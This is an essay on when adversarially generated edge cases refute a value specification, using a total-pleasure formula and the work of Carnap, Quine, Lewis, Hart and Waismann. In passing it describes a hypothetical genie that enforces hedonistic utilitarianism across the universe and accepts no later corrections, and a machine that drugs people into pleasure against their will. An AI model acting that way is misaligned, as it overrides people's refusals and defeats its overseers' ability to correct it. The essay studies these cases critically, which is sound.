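# Judging whether an adversarially generated edge case refutes a value specification

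## Value specifications, searches for edge cases, and the claim of refutation

A value specification states exactly which outcomes or actions are better than others. It may be a mathematical formula, a reward function (the score that a learning program tries to raise) or a written rulebook. Philosophers have long proposed such statements as theories of what is good. Developers of artificial intelligence now write them because a machine that chooses between actions needs some standard to choose by. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) lists several such standards, including reward functions, utility functions (which give every state of the world a number), constitutional principles, and models of preference that a program learns from people's choices. He argues that no such specification can by itself keep an increasingly capable system aligned with human values, partly because values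 such as liberty and equality share no common scale. His argument covers all specifications, whereas most testing tries to find out whether one particular specification gets something wrong.

The usual way to test a value specification is to describe an edge case, often an unusual or extreme situation, and compare what the specification implies about it with people's judgment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, invented a famous one to test the view that only inner experience matters. Returning to it in 1989, he explained that one way to discover that a view is inadequate is to check its consequences in particular cases, sometimes extreme ones. Philosophers have long worked this way, and they regularly find counterexamples. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recall that after Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples to the definition of knowledge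 as justified true belief in 1963, each new definition met new counterexamples, and they see moral theories on the same "merry-go-round".

### How a search works

A philosopher thinks up cases one at a time. An adversarial search does the same work in bulk, as a loop:

1. Generate many candidate cases, by hand, at random or with a language model.
2. Apply the specification to each case and record its verdict.
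3. Obtain a judgment of the same case from people, or from a model standing in for them.
4. Keep the cases where verdict and judgment lie furthest apart, vary them, and start again.

Suppose the verdict and the judgment on a case c are numbers, S(c) and J(c). The search then ranks cases by the gap |S(c) − J(c)|. A mistake in either S or J makes the gap large, so the ranking alone doesn't show where the mistake is. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty with edge cases.

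In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a large search of roughly this kind on the written rulebooks that AI companies use to train their models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers kept scenarios where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5.

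The selected cases did point to problems in OpenAI's published rulebook. Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against it. All five answers failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most. Some of these failures came from rules that conflict, such as an instruction to assume good intentions and a restriction on risky information. But no panel of people took part in the scoring, and the judge models agreed with one another only moderately. A search like this can find places where a rulebook is contradictory or vague, but determining whether the rulebook departs from what people value requires people's judgments.

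### Total pleasure and three finds against it

The example from here on is a simple specification, total pleasure, which defines the value of a world as the sum of every mind's pleasure over time.

$$V(w) = \sum_{i \in M(w)} \int_{b_i}^{d_i} p_i(t)\, dt$$

Here *w* is a world, a whole history from beginning to end, and *V(w)* is its value. *M(w)* is the set of all minds that ever exist in *w*. Mind *i* begins at time *b<sub>i</sub>* and ends at time *d<sub>i</sub>*, and *p<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the intensity of its pleasure at time *t*, with pain as a negative number. The integral is the area under one mind's pleasure curve, and the sum adds these areas. One world is better than another exactly when its total is higher. Ten people who each have one hour at intensity 5 contribute 50, and so does one person who has ten such hours.

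The formula counts only the area under the happiness curve. Nozick observed that a life of rising happiness and one of falling happiness can have the same area, and he thought most people would prefer the rising one, even if its area were slightly smaller. This objection is mild and concerns ordinary lives. A search for edge cases quickly finds stranger ones, because the formula sets no upper limit on the number of minds or the intensity of their pleasure. People respond differently to three of the cases it could find.

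*Forced bliss.* A hospital gives a thousand patients a drug that keeps them in intense pleasure for the rest of their lives, although all of them refused it beforehand. Suppose their pleasure would otherwise have averaged an intensity of 2, the drug raises it to 9 without shortening any life, and nobody outside ever learns of it. Total pleasure then ranks the drugged world higher, by 7 units per patient per hour. The formula has no term for refusal. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a similar case, in which a machine built to maximise human pleasure uses drugs or surgery to make a single experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, as pleasurable as possible. They appeal to an intuitive negative reaction, without survey evidence. Still, the judgment against this ranking looks firm, because the patients have still refused if an implant replaces the drug or a comfortable house replaces the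 hospital.

*The experience machine.* Nozick's machine gives its users any experiences they want while they float in a tank, believing that everything is real. If pleasure is all that matters, it is hard to see why anyone should decline a lifetime of it, yet most people say they would. Their answers change with the wording, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* reports a study by Dan Weijers in which 84% declined Nozick's 1974 offer, while 55% chose pleasure over reality for a stranger who had already spent half her life connected.

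Suppose that a computer running the right program can feel pleasure. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise, wire by wire, with a layer of insulation that starts out too thin to block any current and slowly thickens. He argues that the process begins with one computer and one stream of experience and ends with two of each. While the insulation still leaks, he thinks we could either speak of a fractional number of minds or call the number indeterminate and treat fractions as a refinement of a concept that was "too blunt" for the case. Bostrom stops at two computers, but twenty rounds of splitting would produce more than a million. Ordinary thought about minds has never needed a rule for counting them in such cases, so if the process stopped while every layer still leaked, an hour of pleasure at intensity 5 could be worth 5 units or more than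 5,000,000, depending on how one counts the minds.

Other ways of multiplying minds raise similar problems. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how robots and monsters might break*, imagines a being that divides into a million individuals, claims a vote and a cookie for each, and then merges again. At that point, he writes, "our theories and intuitions start to break". Existing language models raise the question too, since one model holds many conversations at once, on hardware that many users share. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider whether the mind, if there is one, belongs to the whole model, to its run through a single conversation, or to the persona it adopts, and they allow that no one answer may be clearly correct. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, are one agent or seventeen. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points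 out that if such systems could be conscious, a widely used model might on some readings amount to one subject for every active conversation. A sum of total pleasure could then include millions of terms for that model instead of one.

### The refutation argument

A critic may present any of the three finds as a refutation, arguing that total pleasure misstates what people value because it gives a verdict we don't share. This inference, the refutation argument, needs four premises.

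- The *derivation premise*: the specification really does give, on the case as described, the verdict that the critic reports.
- The *scope premise*: whoever put the specification forward meant it to match people's judgment on cases of this kind.
- The *competence premise*: the concept that the specification is supposed to capture has a verdict on the case.
- The *reliability premise*: people judge the case contrary to the specification, and that judgment is good evidence of what they value.

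If all four premises are true, the specification is wrong about at least one case it was supposed to get right. One exception is enough to refute a statement about every such case, so a defender of the specification has to deny at least one premise.

There is little to deny in the forced bliss case. The usual objection to the derivation premise, that such a hospital would spread dread and so lower the total, fails because the case stipulates that nobody outside ever learns of the drug. The concept of a good outcome seems to apply well to situations involving patients and refusals, and the judgment against the hospital does not seem to depend on how the case is worded.

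The experience machine casts doubt on the reliability premise. If people decline to plug in because they prefer the life they think they already have (status quo bias), their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality for its own sake. De Brigard (2025) presses this objection in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. The derivation premise is also weaker here than it looks. Nozick was arguing against a view about what makes a life good for the person living it, whereas total pleasure is the sum of everyone's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who wants the most happiness overall should probably stay out of the machine and persuade two or more other people to get in. The machine tests total pleasure only if we add that the user's choice makes no difference to anyone else.

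In the case of the computer that could be counted as one mind or a million, the competence premise fails. The derivation premise needs a repair first, because *V(w)* has no value until somebody decides what belongs in *M(w)*. A counting rule, such as one mind for each strand of the computer, repairs the derivation by giving total pleasure a definite value. But the rule came from the person who wrote it. If the ordinary concept of a mind doesn't settle how to count leaky strands, it implies no answer for that value to contradict, whatever people say when an interviewer presses them.

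The scope premise depends more on what the specification is for than on the case. A health office might use total pleasure to choose between a pain clinic and a swimming pool, and never mean it to cover machines that split. Someone might also knowingly accept a mismatch as a consequence of explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that can be used in its place. Such an excuse is much weaker for a specification meant to govern a powerful machine. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", which enforces whatever moral principles it is given, literally and throughout the universe, so every case it could bring about is in scope.

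So a mismatch between specification and judgment has at least five possible diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Premise that fails | Natural response |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the specification | None | Revise the specification or give it up |
| Misapplied specification or underdescribed case | Derivation | Redo the calculation or complete the description |
| Case outside the intended scope | Scope | State the limit openly |
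| Case the concept does not decide | Competence | Choose a ruling on other grounds, or leave the case open |
| Misjudged case | Reliability | Keep the specification and re-examine the judgment |

More than one row can apply to the same case, as the experience machine shows. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases differently, dividing hard requests to language models into those where objectives conflict, those where people with a legitimate stake disagree, and those where information is missing. The third kind is the same as the underdescribed case. Disagreement has no row of its own in the table, but it complicates the judgment. Two groups may firmly judge a case in opposite ways, and the specification can then be flawed as a statement of one group's values and correct for the other's.

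### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a designer takes people's refusal to enter the experience machine at face value and patches total pleasure by multiplying each *p<sub>i</sub>(t)* by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as a mind loses touch with reality. If the refusal came from status quo bias, the original formula was right on this point and the new one is wrong. The error also reaches well beyond the experience machine, because the new formula discounts the happiness of a bedridden woman who spends her days in a virtual world. Patching in response to individual complaints is already a working method for written rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person flags a classification as wrong and an AI system redrafts the relevant rules. Once a person accepts the change, prompts,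 labelling guidelines and test suites are regenerated from the new text. The redraft is checked for consistency with the other rules, but a mistaken complaint that fits those rules well enough could pass, and the prompts, guidelines and tests would all inherit the mistake.

In philosophy, textbooks for decades treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. Weijers listed twenty-eight scholars who called the refutation a success. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimental studies have since undermined that confidence. Hedonism may still be false, but much of the profession rejected it on evidence that few had checked.

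The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real flaw because the case is bizarre or the judgment against the specification seems naive. Nozick saw that someone who settles every case by applying the view under test can never find out that it is wrong, so he asked readers willing to enter the experience machine to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse. Such a mistake may do little harm for a while if the specification only describes people's values, but not if it steers a strong optimiser, because the bizarre worlds score highest and the optimiser will pursue them. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, given hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory behind total pleasure, fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is, and accepts no later corrections.

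## When a mismatch with ordinary judgment counts against an exact definition

Someone who defends total pleasure as the definition of value can dismiss an edge case without claiming that people misjudge it. They can instead deny the scope premise, that the formula must match people's judgment in that case. Exact definitions in science and mathematics are routinely exempted from this requirement, often with good reason. It is harder to tell whether a value specification should be exempt, because its whole purpose may be to match what people value.

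### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap gave his fullest account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. The theorist first says which use of the inexact concept is at issue, mostly by describing cases where it clearly applies or clearly doesn't, and then gives explicit rules for an exact concept to use in its place. The first step limits the definition's scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" but not in "true friend", so failing to fit the second use doesn't count against his definition.

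Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree.

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept instead of the old one in the contexts that matter, although "considerable differences are permitted".
- *Exactness*: the rules for using it are more precise than before.
- *Fruitfulness*: it allows theorists to state many laws or generalisations.
- *Simplicity*: its definition, and the laws that contain it, are simple. Carnap used this criterion only to choose between candidates that already did well enough on the others.

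Carnap's standard example is the word "fish". The everyday concept once included whales, and it serves a fishmonger well. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales because they are warm-blooded. The new concept matches everyday speech less closely, but biologists accept the mismatch because they can state more general truths about the group.

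An explication can also settle questions that the old concept left open. For example, a thermometer can show which of two baths is warmer when they differ by 0.04 degrees Fahrenheit, and this contradicts no bather's judgment. In the whale case, the definition overturned a judgment that people held, which only a gain elsewhere could justify. Even then, Brun notes, an explication is more or less adequate for the theory it serves, and there is no single correct one.

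### Quine's ordered pair

W. V. Quine's favourite example, in *Word and Object* (1960), shows a mismatch that costs nothing at all. An ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ is one object that stands for two things in a definite order. Mathematicians use pairs to treat relations as sets: "is a parent of", for instance, becomes the set of all pairs in which the first person is a parent of the second. It is unclear what sort of object a pair is. According to Raab (2021), in *Quine on Explication*, Quine thought the question could be dropped once we saw that pairs have to meet just one condition:

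$$\text{if } \langle x,y\rangle = \langle z,w\rangle, \text{ then } x=z \text{ and } y=w.$$

Kazimierz Kuratowski and Norbert Wiener each proposed a set that could do the work. (Wiener used an older logical system, so the second formula is Quine's rendering of his idea.)

$$\text{Kuratowski: } \langle x,y\rangle = \{\{x\},\{x,y\}\}$$

$$\text{Wiener: } \langle x,y\rangle = \{\{x\},\{y,\varnothing\}\}$$

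Curly brackets enclose the members of a set, in no particular order, and ∅ is the empty set, which has no members.

Both definitions meet the condition. Suppose Kuratowski's definition gives the same set for ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨z, w⟩. The only member shared by {x} and {x, y} is x, and the only member shared by {z} and {z, w} is z, so x = z. Combining the members of the inner sets gives {x, y} for the first pair and {x, w} for the second. These must be equal, so y = w.

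Under Wiener's definition, suppose that {{x}, {y, ∅}} and {{z}, {w, ∅}} are the same set. If {x} = {z} and {y, ∅} = {w, ∅}, then x = z and y = w, as the condition requires. The other possibility is that {x} = {w, ∅} and {y, ∅} = {z}. Since {x} and {z} have only one member each, x, y, z and w must then all be the empty set, so the condition still holds.

The definitions disagree about other things. For the ordered pair of Ann and Bob, the empty set belongs to one of the pair's members on Wiener's definition, but to neither on Kuratowski's. If Ann is paired with herself, Wiener's set has two members, while Kuratowski's is {{Ann}}, which has one. No use that anyone makes of ordered pairs depends on these differences. Quine called such consequences don't-cares, and he answered the question of which definition is right with "All are".

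Someone might feel strongly that the empty set doesn't belong in the ordered pair of Ann and Bob. That feeling would not be evidence against Wiener's definition, because he didn't offer it as an account of people's intuitions about what pairs contain.

### Lewis's rule

Unlike ordered pairs, the concepts of a cause and a good outcome don't come with a written condition that a definition must satisfy, so a theorist has to work largely from people's judgments about cases. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Causation*, proposed a rule for how far to defer to those judgments. When common sense gives a firm and uncontroversial answer about a case that isn't too far-fetched, a theory must give the same answer or it is in "bad trouble". When people are undecided or disagree, or when they seem to be judging a far-fetched case by false analogy with everyday ones, we can accept whatever answer comes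 from the theory that does best on the clearer cases. Lewis called these cases "spoils to the victor", a phrase he borrowed from D. M. Armstrong. He thought it better still if the theory left the hard cases undecided, because that would explain why people are undecided too.

Lewis developed the rule using deaths with several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the simplest form of his analysis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose you are one of eight soldiers in a firing squad, and all eight bullets go through the prisoner's heart. He would have died without your shot, so on the simple analysis you didn't cause his death, and by the same reasoning neither did anyone else. For years Lewis thought people had no firm opinion about such cases, and he left them as spoils.

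Suppose that you shoot a man whom seven other gunmen are stalking. He dies on Tuesday morning from a bullet in the back. Without you, he would have died on Wednesday evening from a bullet in the chest. Lewis found it hard to say whether that would have been the same death, and doubted that more detail would help, because our standards for what makes a different event are vague. His analysis is undecided on the same point, which is what he wanted from a theory in such a case. But people have no doubt that your shot caused the man's death, even if the other gunmen gave up only when they saw him dead. If it would have been the same death either way, the simple analysis gives the wrong answer to an easy question, and Lewis accepted that he had to amend it.

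Lewis rejected an amendment under which the slightest difference in time or manner makes a different death, because it counts as causes things that people firmly deny are causes. The amendment does make every soldier in a firing squad a cause, since eight bullets cause a different death from seven. But nine bullets would also have caused a different death, so a soldier who refused to fire becomes a cause too. So does a big dinner eaten before a box of poisoned chocolates, because a full stomach slows the poison.

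Lewis deferred less to ordinary judgment in a stranger case. Infinitely many backup processes could each have produced some effect, but something cuts one off 128 seconds before the effect, another 64 seconds before, another 32, and so on, so that some are still running at every moment before the effect. People readily say that the process which ran to completion was the cause. Lewis was willing to let a theory disagree, because the case violates assumptions that shaped our habits of judging causes. He was therefore denying the refutation argument's premise that the judgment is reliable, although he grouped the case with those where people have no settled answer.

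By this rule, the hospital that drugs its patients against their will counts heavily against defining value as total pleasure. It is odd that nobody outside ever finds out, but hospitals, drugs and refusals are ordinary things, and people formed their judgments about them in this world. A computer halfway through splitting into two is a much better candidate for a case that the otherwise best definition may decide.

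### When a simple theory outweighs a firm judgment

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives firm judgments less weight than Lewis did. He defends the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which most philosophers gave up after Gettier. Suppose a man reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows the time. Weatherson grants that this denial is intuitively compelling, and sets aside survey evidence that not everyone shares such intuitions, but argues that the definition might still be right.

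Weatherson's reason is that agreement with our judgments about cases is one of four tests of a theory. A theory should also avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, be simple, and pick out something of theoretical importance. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief conflicts with our judgments about stopped clocks, but it may beat its rivals on the other three tests by enough to win overall. Intuitions count for more when they are strong, and for less when the case is obscure or when someone can explain why we would have the intuition even if it were false. Weatherson allows a theory to be "reformist", but one that contradicted nearly all our judgments would be false for that reason.

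Matching intuition more closely can even make a theory worse. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose, and it treats outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral point. Weatherson says that defining a good decision as one that prospect theory recommends would match intuition in more cases than standard decision theory does. But the best choice could then change just because somebody redescribed the same options so that a different point seemed neutral, and a theory of good decisions shouldn't allow that, however many intuitions it matches.

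Carnap thought that biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with a better one. Weatherson argues instead that people who called whales fish were wrong. On his view, a word means the property that best combines agreement with the word's use and naturalness, which is roughly how well the property groups things that belong together. A follower of Carnap can therefore answer a counterexample by denying the scope premise, since the new concept was never supposed to match the old judgment, but a follower of Weatherson has to deny the reliability premise and say that the judgment was mistaken. In the case of forced bliss, the second defence means telling people that they are wrong to think the drugged world worse, and showing this takes more than a tidy formula.

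Weatherson might reply that moral philosophers already think this way. They rarely treat it as fatal to utilitarianism that the action that produces the most welfare sometimes seems wrong, and he believes philosophers of knowledge should learn from them. He also has good evidence that moral intuitions can be wrong. Slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and Peter Unger found that our judgments about preventing suffering shift with how conspicuous the suffering is. But simplicity played little part in correcting these errors. People turned against slavery because they came to see that it violated other things they cared about.

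The argument from simplicity is weak even for knowledge. Weatherson calls it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that we should keep defining knowledge as justified true belief, and *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, which examines his defence, concludes that knowledge is something else. The argument is weaker still for people's values as a whole. A definition of fish can pick out a natural group, but we have no comparable reason to expect one short formula to cover liberty, comfort, loyalty and everything else that people value. If Spizzirri is right that some of these share no common scale, we have reason to expect that no such formula exists.

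### Who decides what is a don't-care

A defender of total pleasure could say that the concept of a better outcome exists to compare amounts of happiness, so whether anyone refused the drug is a don't-care. This reply works against every counterexample if the defender alone chooses the concept's purposes. Raab asks whose purposes count on Quine's account, and who judges whether a definition serves them. The problem hardly arises for ordered pairs, because a single line states everything mathematicians require of them. Quine admitted that it is unusual for requirements to be so short and explicit. Nobody has such a list of requirements for a value specification, and anyone who writes one is making a claim about what people value, which can be false.

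It helps to check whether anyone had a reason to ask the question before the definition existed. Nobody needed to know whether an ordered pair contained the empty set before Wiener defined pairs as sets, but patients cared about refusing treatment long before anyone proposed to add up their pleasure.

Lewis had classed every symmetrical case like the firing squad as spoils, but he had to take the label back for many of them after Martin Bunzl (1979) examined the standard examples in more detail. In one example, two nerve cells fire together, and either alone would have made a third one fire. Bunzl pointed out that there is very often an event in between that needs both. For instance, the two cells might jointly set off a sluggish cell that responds only to double stimulation, and this cell might be what actually makes the third one fire. Once people notice the sluggish cell, they can clearly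 see that both of the original cells were causes. Lewis wrote of his earlier opinion, "All that is wrong." He kept as spoils only cases with no such event in between, which would require perfectly sharp thresholds that nature doesn't seem to contain. In *Causation As Influence* he reported that he had changed his mind yet again about how to repair the analysis. Lewis's own theory stood to gain from treating these cases as undecided, and it took Bunzl's fuller description to show that many of them weren't.

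Quine took the term "don't-care" from computer engineers, who were using a simplification method he had helped to develop. A circuit designer writes a table with a row for every combination of inputs and marks a row with a *d* if its output is unspecified, perhaps because that combination can never occur. As *Minimization of Boolean Functions* explains, the designer later replaces the *d* with a 0 or a 1, usually whichever makes the circuit simpler. For example, a display for decimal digits might have four input wires, which allow sixteen combinations for only ten digits and so leave six rows free.

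The circuit still does something when one of the six don't-care inputs arrives. In some early processors, unassigned instruction codes had effects, and programmers called them undocumented instructions. Later processors did more checking for errors, and programmers learned that it was in their interest to give up the don't-care attitude. A case that one designer ignores may occur in someone else's work. The same can happen with a concept that has open texture, meaning that it has no rule for cases its users didn't foresee. The number of minds in a half-split computer doesn't matter to a health office today, but it would matter to a company that could build and run millions of such computers.

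### Whether the licence to revise extends to values

When biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, fishmongers kept the older meaning of the word. The change didn't harm the whales, and both concepts remain in use for different purposes. It is harder to keep both concepts when a specification is used to choose between actions. If a hospital acts to maximize total pleasure, its patients can't fall back on the ordinary concept of a good outcome, because the formula has already determined what happens to them.

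Peter Strawson objected to explication in general, arguing that replacing a concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem but only "change[s] the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language, and disappear once we speak more precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where he was right. Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about scientific confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. This paradox came from confusing two ideas, that evidence makes a hypothesis likely and that it only makes the hypothesis likelier than before. Some of the assumptions are about one idea and some are about the other, so the paradox disappears when we separate the two ideas.

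Forced bliss may be ambiguous in this way. Perhaps people who condemn the hospital mean that it acted wrongly, and would agree, if asked separately, that the world with more pleasure is better. Their judgment would then count against any machine that chooses actions by total pleasure, since it would give the drug, but not against total pleasure as a ranking of worlds. Greater precision would show which specification the case refutes, but the machine's rules would still have to account for the patients' refusal.

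*Rescued from the Rubbish Bin* (2004) raises a different challenge by asking Lewis why anyone who isn't studying the English word "cause" should want a theory that matches our firm intuitions about causes. The article recommends using intuitions only as guides to building a theoretically useful concept, although it still draws an important constraint from the best-known counterexamples to theories like Lewis's. The challenge is easy to answer when the subject is people's values, because someone with no interest in the word "good" still cares whether a hospital drugs him.

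Lewis had a more general reason for deferring to common sense, which Nolan describes in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*. Lewis thought theorists had to keep most of what they already believed because their abilities were too limited to build an adequate theory from nothing, not because common sense had an infallible power of intuition. How much to change was "a matter of balance and judgement". The designer of a value specification is in much the same position, but has the added difficulty that the beliefs in question belong mostly to other people.

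Carnap's criteria need a different order of priority when a specification is meant to capture what people value. Similarity to ordinary judgment has to come first in cases where that judgment is firm. Brun distinguishes explication, which serves theories, from other ways of re-engineering concepts that have different aims and therefore different standards. Simplicity and fruitfulness can decide between specifications that match firm judgments about equally well, and they can settle cases on which people have no view. But they can't justify overturning a firm judgment without evidence that it is mistaken, such as a conflict with something the same people value more.

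A narrower purpose can still justify an exemption. Suppose the health office with its pain clinic and swimming pool announces beforehand that it will use total pleasure to rank only services people are free to decline. Forced bliss is then outside the formula's scope, and the mismatch is harmless. If the office announced this only after a critic had found the case, the exemption would deserve more suspicion. If it later used the same formula to rank compulsory sedation programmes in nursing homes, it would lose the exemption, and the case of the thousand patients who refused the drug would count against the formula.

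## Cases on which a concept gives no verdict

Someone who proposes total pleasure as the formula can't defend it by saying it was meant for a narrow range of cases if it will govern a machine that could bring about almost any case. Another defence is to deny the competence premise and say that people's concept of a better outcome doesn't settle the case. If it doesn't, the formula's verdict can't contradict it, however odd that verdict looks. But anyone can call an awkward case undecided, so this defence has to explain how a concept that works well every day can fail to settle a case, and how to tell when that has happened.

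### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann gave the best-known account of such cases in 1945. Suppose a creature you took for a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You might say that it is a cat with extraordinary properties, or that it belongs to a new species. Waismann thought that our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which description is right, and he called this feature of words open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives a more exact definition, on which a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies.

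Even a scientific definition can leave such gaps. In Waismann's day, gold seemed to have a perfectly precise definition in terms of the light it emits. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but also gave off a new sort of radiation. He explained that people had defined gold only well enough to tell it from other metals and alloys, because they needed nothing more.

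Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in section 142 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the use of a word is clearly prescribed only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. His example is weighing a lump of cheese to set its price, which would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Total pleasure relies on similarly ordinary facts about minds. The formula can give each mind a single starting time and a single ending time because every mind that we know of begins once, ends once and never merges with another.

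Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein and prefers Wittgenstein's version, partly because Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The competence premise depends on that distinction. Someone puzzled by the strange gold may lack a fact about the metal that a chemist could discover, or the word "gold" may lack a rule for such a metal. Of these, only the missing rule would make the premise false.

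### Core, penumbra and purpose

Legal theorists meet the same difficulty in written rules. H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart, who drew on Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Law and Language*), argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had a core of standard instances that nobody doubts. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which have some features of the standard ones and lack others. The rule does not dictate a judge's decision in a penumbral case, and logic can't settle it either, because he has to choose an interpretation before he can deduce what follows from it. Hart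 thought the judge could still decide rationally, by considering the social aims that the law ought to serve.

Hart also described a bad way to decide, in which a judge thinks of a car, picks out three of its features (it normally travels on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself), and treats these as necessary and sufficient in every context. The judge then has to count an electric toy car as a vehicle and exclude a bicycle. The formula that ranks worlds by total pleasure may come from a similar mistake. Pleasure is a conspicuous feature of most good outcomes, and the formula makes it the only feature that counts in any context. When the formula ranks two very unfamiliar worlds, the ranking may reflect only its author's choice of feature.

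Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that the meaning of a word doesn't settle even the easy cases. We exclude a noisy car from the park without hesitation because it would defeat any purpose the rule might have, whether that is quiet or the safety of pedestrians. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule forbids it.

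In Fuller's other example, a statute imposes a fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the second man would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects us to answer no.

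Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. On that view, the truck is no longer a core case and the man with the blanket becomes one, but some cases remain undecided because a purpose can be unclear too. Hart later named two handicaps of anyone who tries to regulate the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), thinks the people who train AI systems face the same difficulties. Their position may be worse in one respect. A judge can look behind the text of a rule for its aim, but a value specification is supposed to state the aims themselves, so if people's aims are indeterminate, the trainers have no further source to consult.

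### Why a verdict may be missing

People hesitate over cases for several reasons, and only some of them count against the competence premise.

The most familiar reason a concept gives no verdict on a case is vagueness. No particular grain of sand seems to turn a pile into a heap, and a moral rule that nothing may outweigh severe pain has the same problem with pain that is almost severe. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for instance, that we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The exact figure is arbitrary, but everyone understands what the cutoff is for and roughly where it should go.

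Sometimes a case meets only some of the criteria that normally go together. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually that she brought it up as well. Three different women can now fill these roles, and Blackburn considered it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. The roles don't lie on a scale, so we can't settle the question by drawing a line. New terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother", are enough for most purposes, but not when a will leaves a house to the child's mother, because someone has to inherit it.

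A concept may also presuppose something that turns out to be false. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered a machine whose goal refers to objects in its model of the world. If the machine adopts a better model that doesn't contain those objects, its goal may no longer be well defined, and the machine can't plan until it has some way of carrying the goal over to the new model. A comment under Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) quotes a simple example. A robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants none of them to be blue. The real world is not such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants. The commenter asks what someone who cares about the total amount of happiness would want if no such total existed.

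The computer that splits lengthwise into two, and then into a million, raises this question for total pleasure, because the formula's sum presupposes that a world contains a definite number of minds. Bostrom rejected at least one rule for counting them, that brains in identical states always share a single experience. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so under that rule hurting someone would add no new pain to the world, which Bostrom considered absurd. Our moral judgments can therefore exclude some ways of counting minds. But his argument concerns completely separate brains, and doesn't settle how to count the strands of a computer whose insulation still leaks.

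Finally, the description of a case may leave something out. If you hear only that a hospital gave a thousand patients a drug and that their average pleasure rose from 2 to 9, you might hesitate to say whether this was a change for the better. Once you learn that every patient had refused the drug, you no longer hesitate. The concept gives a verdict once the case is fully described, so underdescription is a fault in the derivation premise, even though it looks like a failure of competence.

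Waismann pointed out that no description is complete, because we can always add another detail. But a missing detail matters only if it would change the answer. We may know the position of every wire in the half-split computer and still not know how many minds it has. Unless there are facts about consciousness that a physical description omits, more detail won't help us count them.

### When all the readings agree

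Vagueness, separated criteria and failed presuppositions have something in common. Each leaves more than one way of making the concept exact. Call one of these ways an admissible reading if it agrees with all the concept's clear cases. Let *R* be the set of admissible readings, and let *V<sub>r</sub>(A)* be the value of *A* on reading *r*. Then

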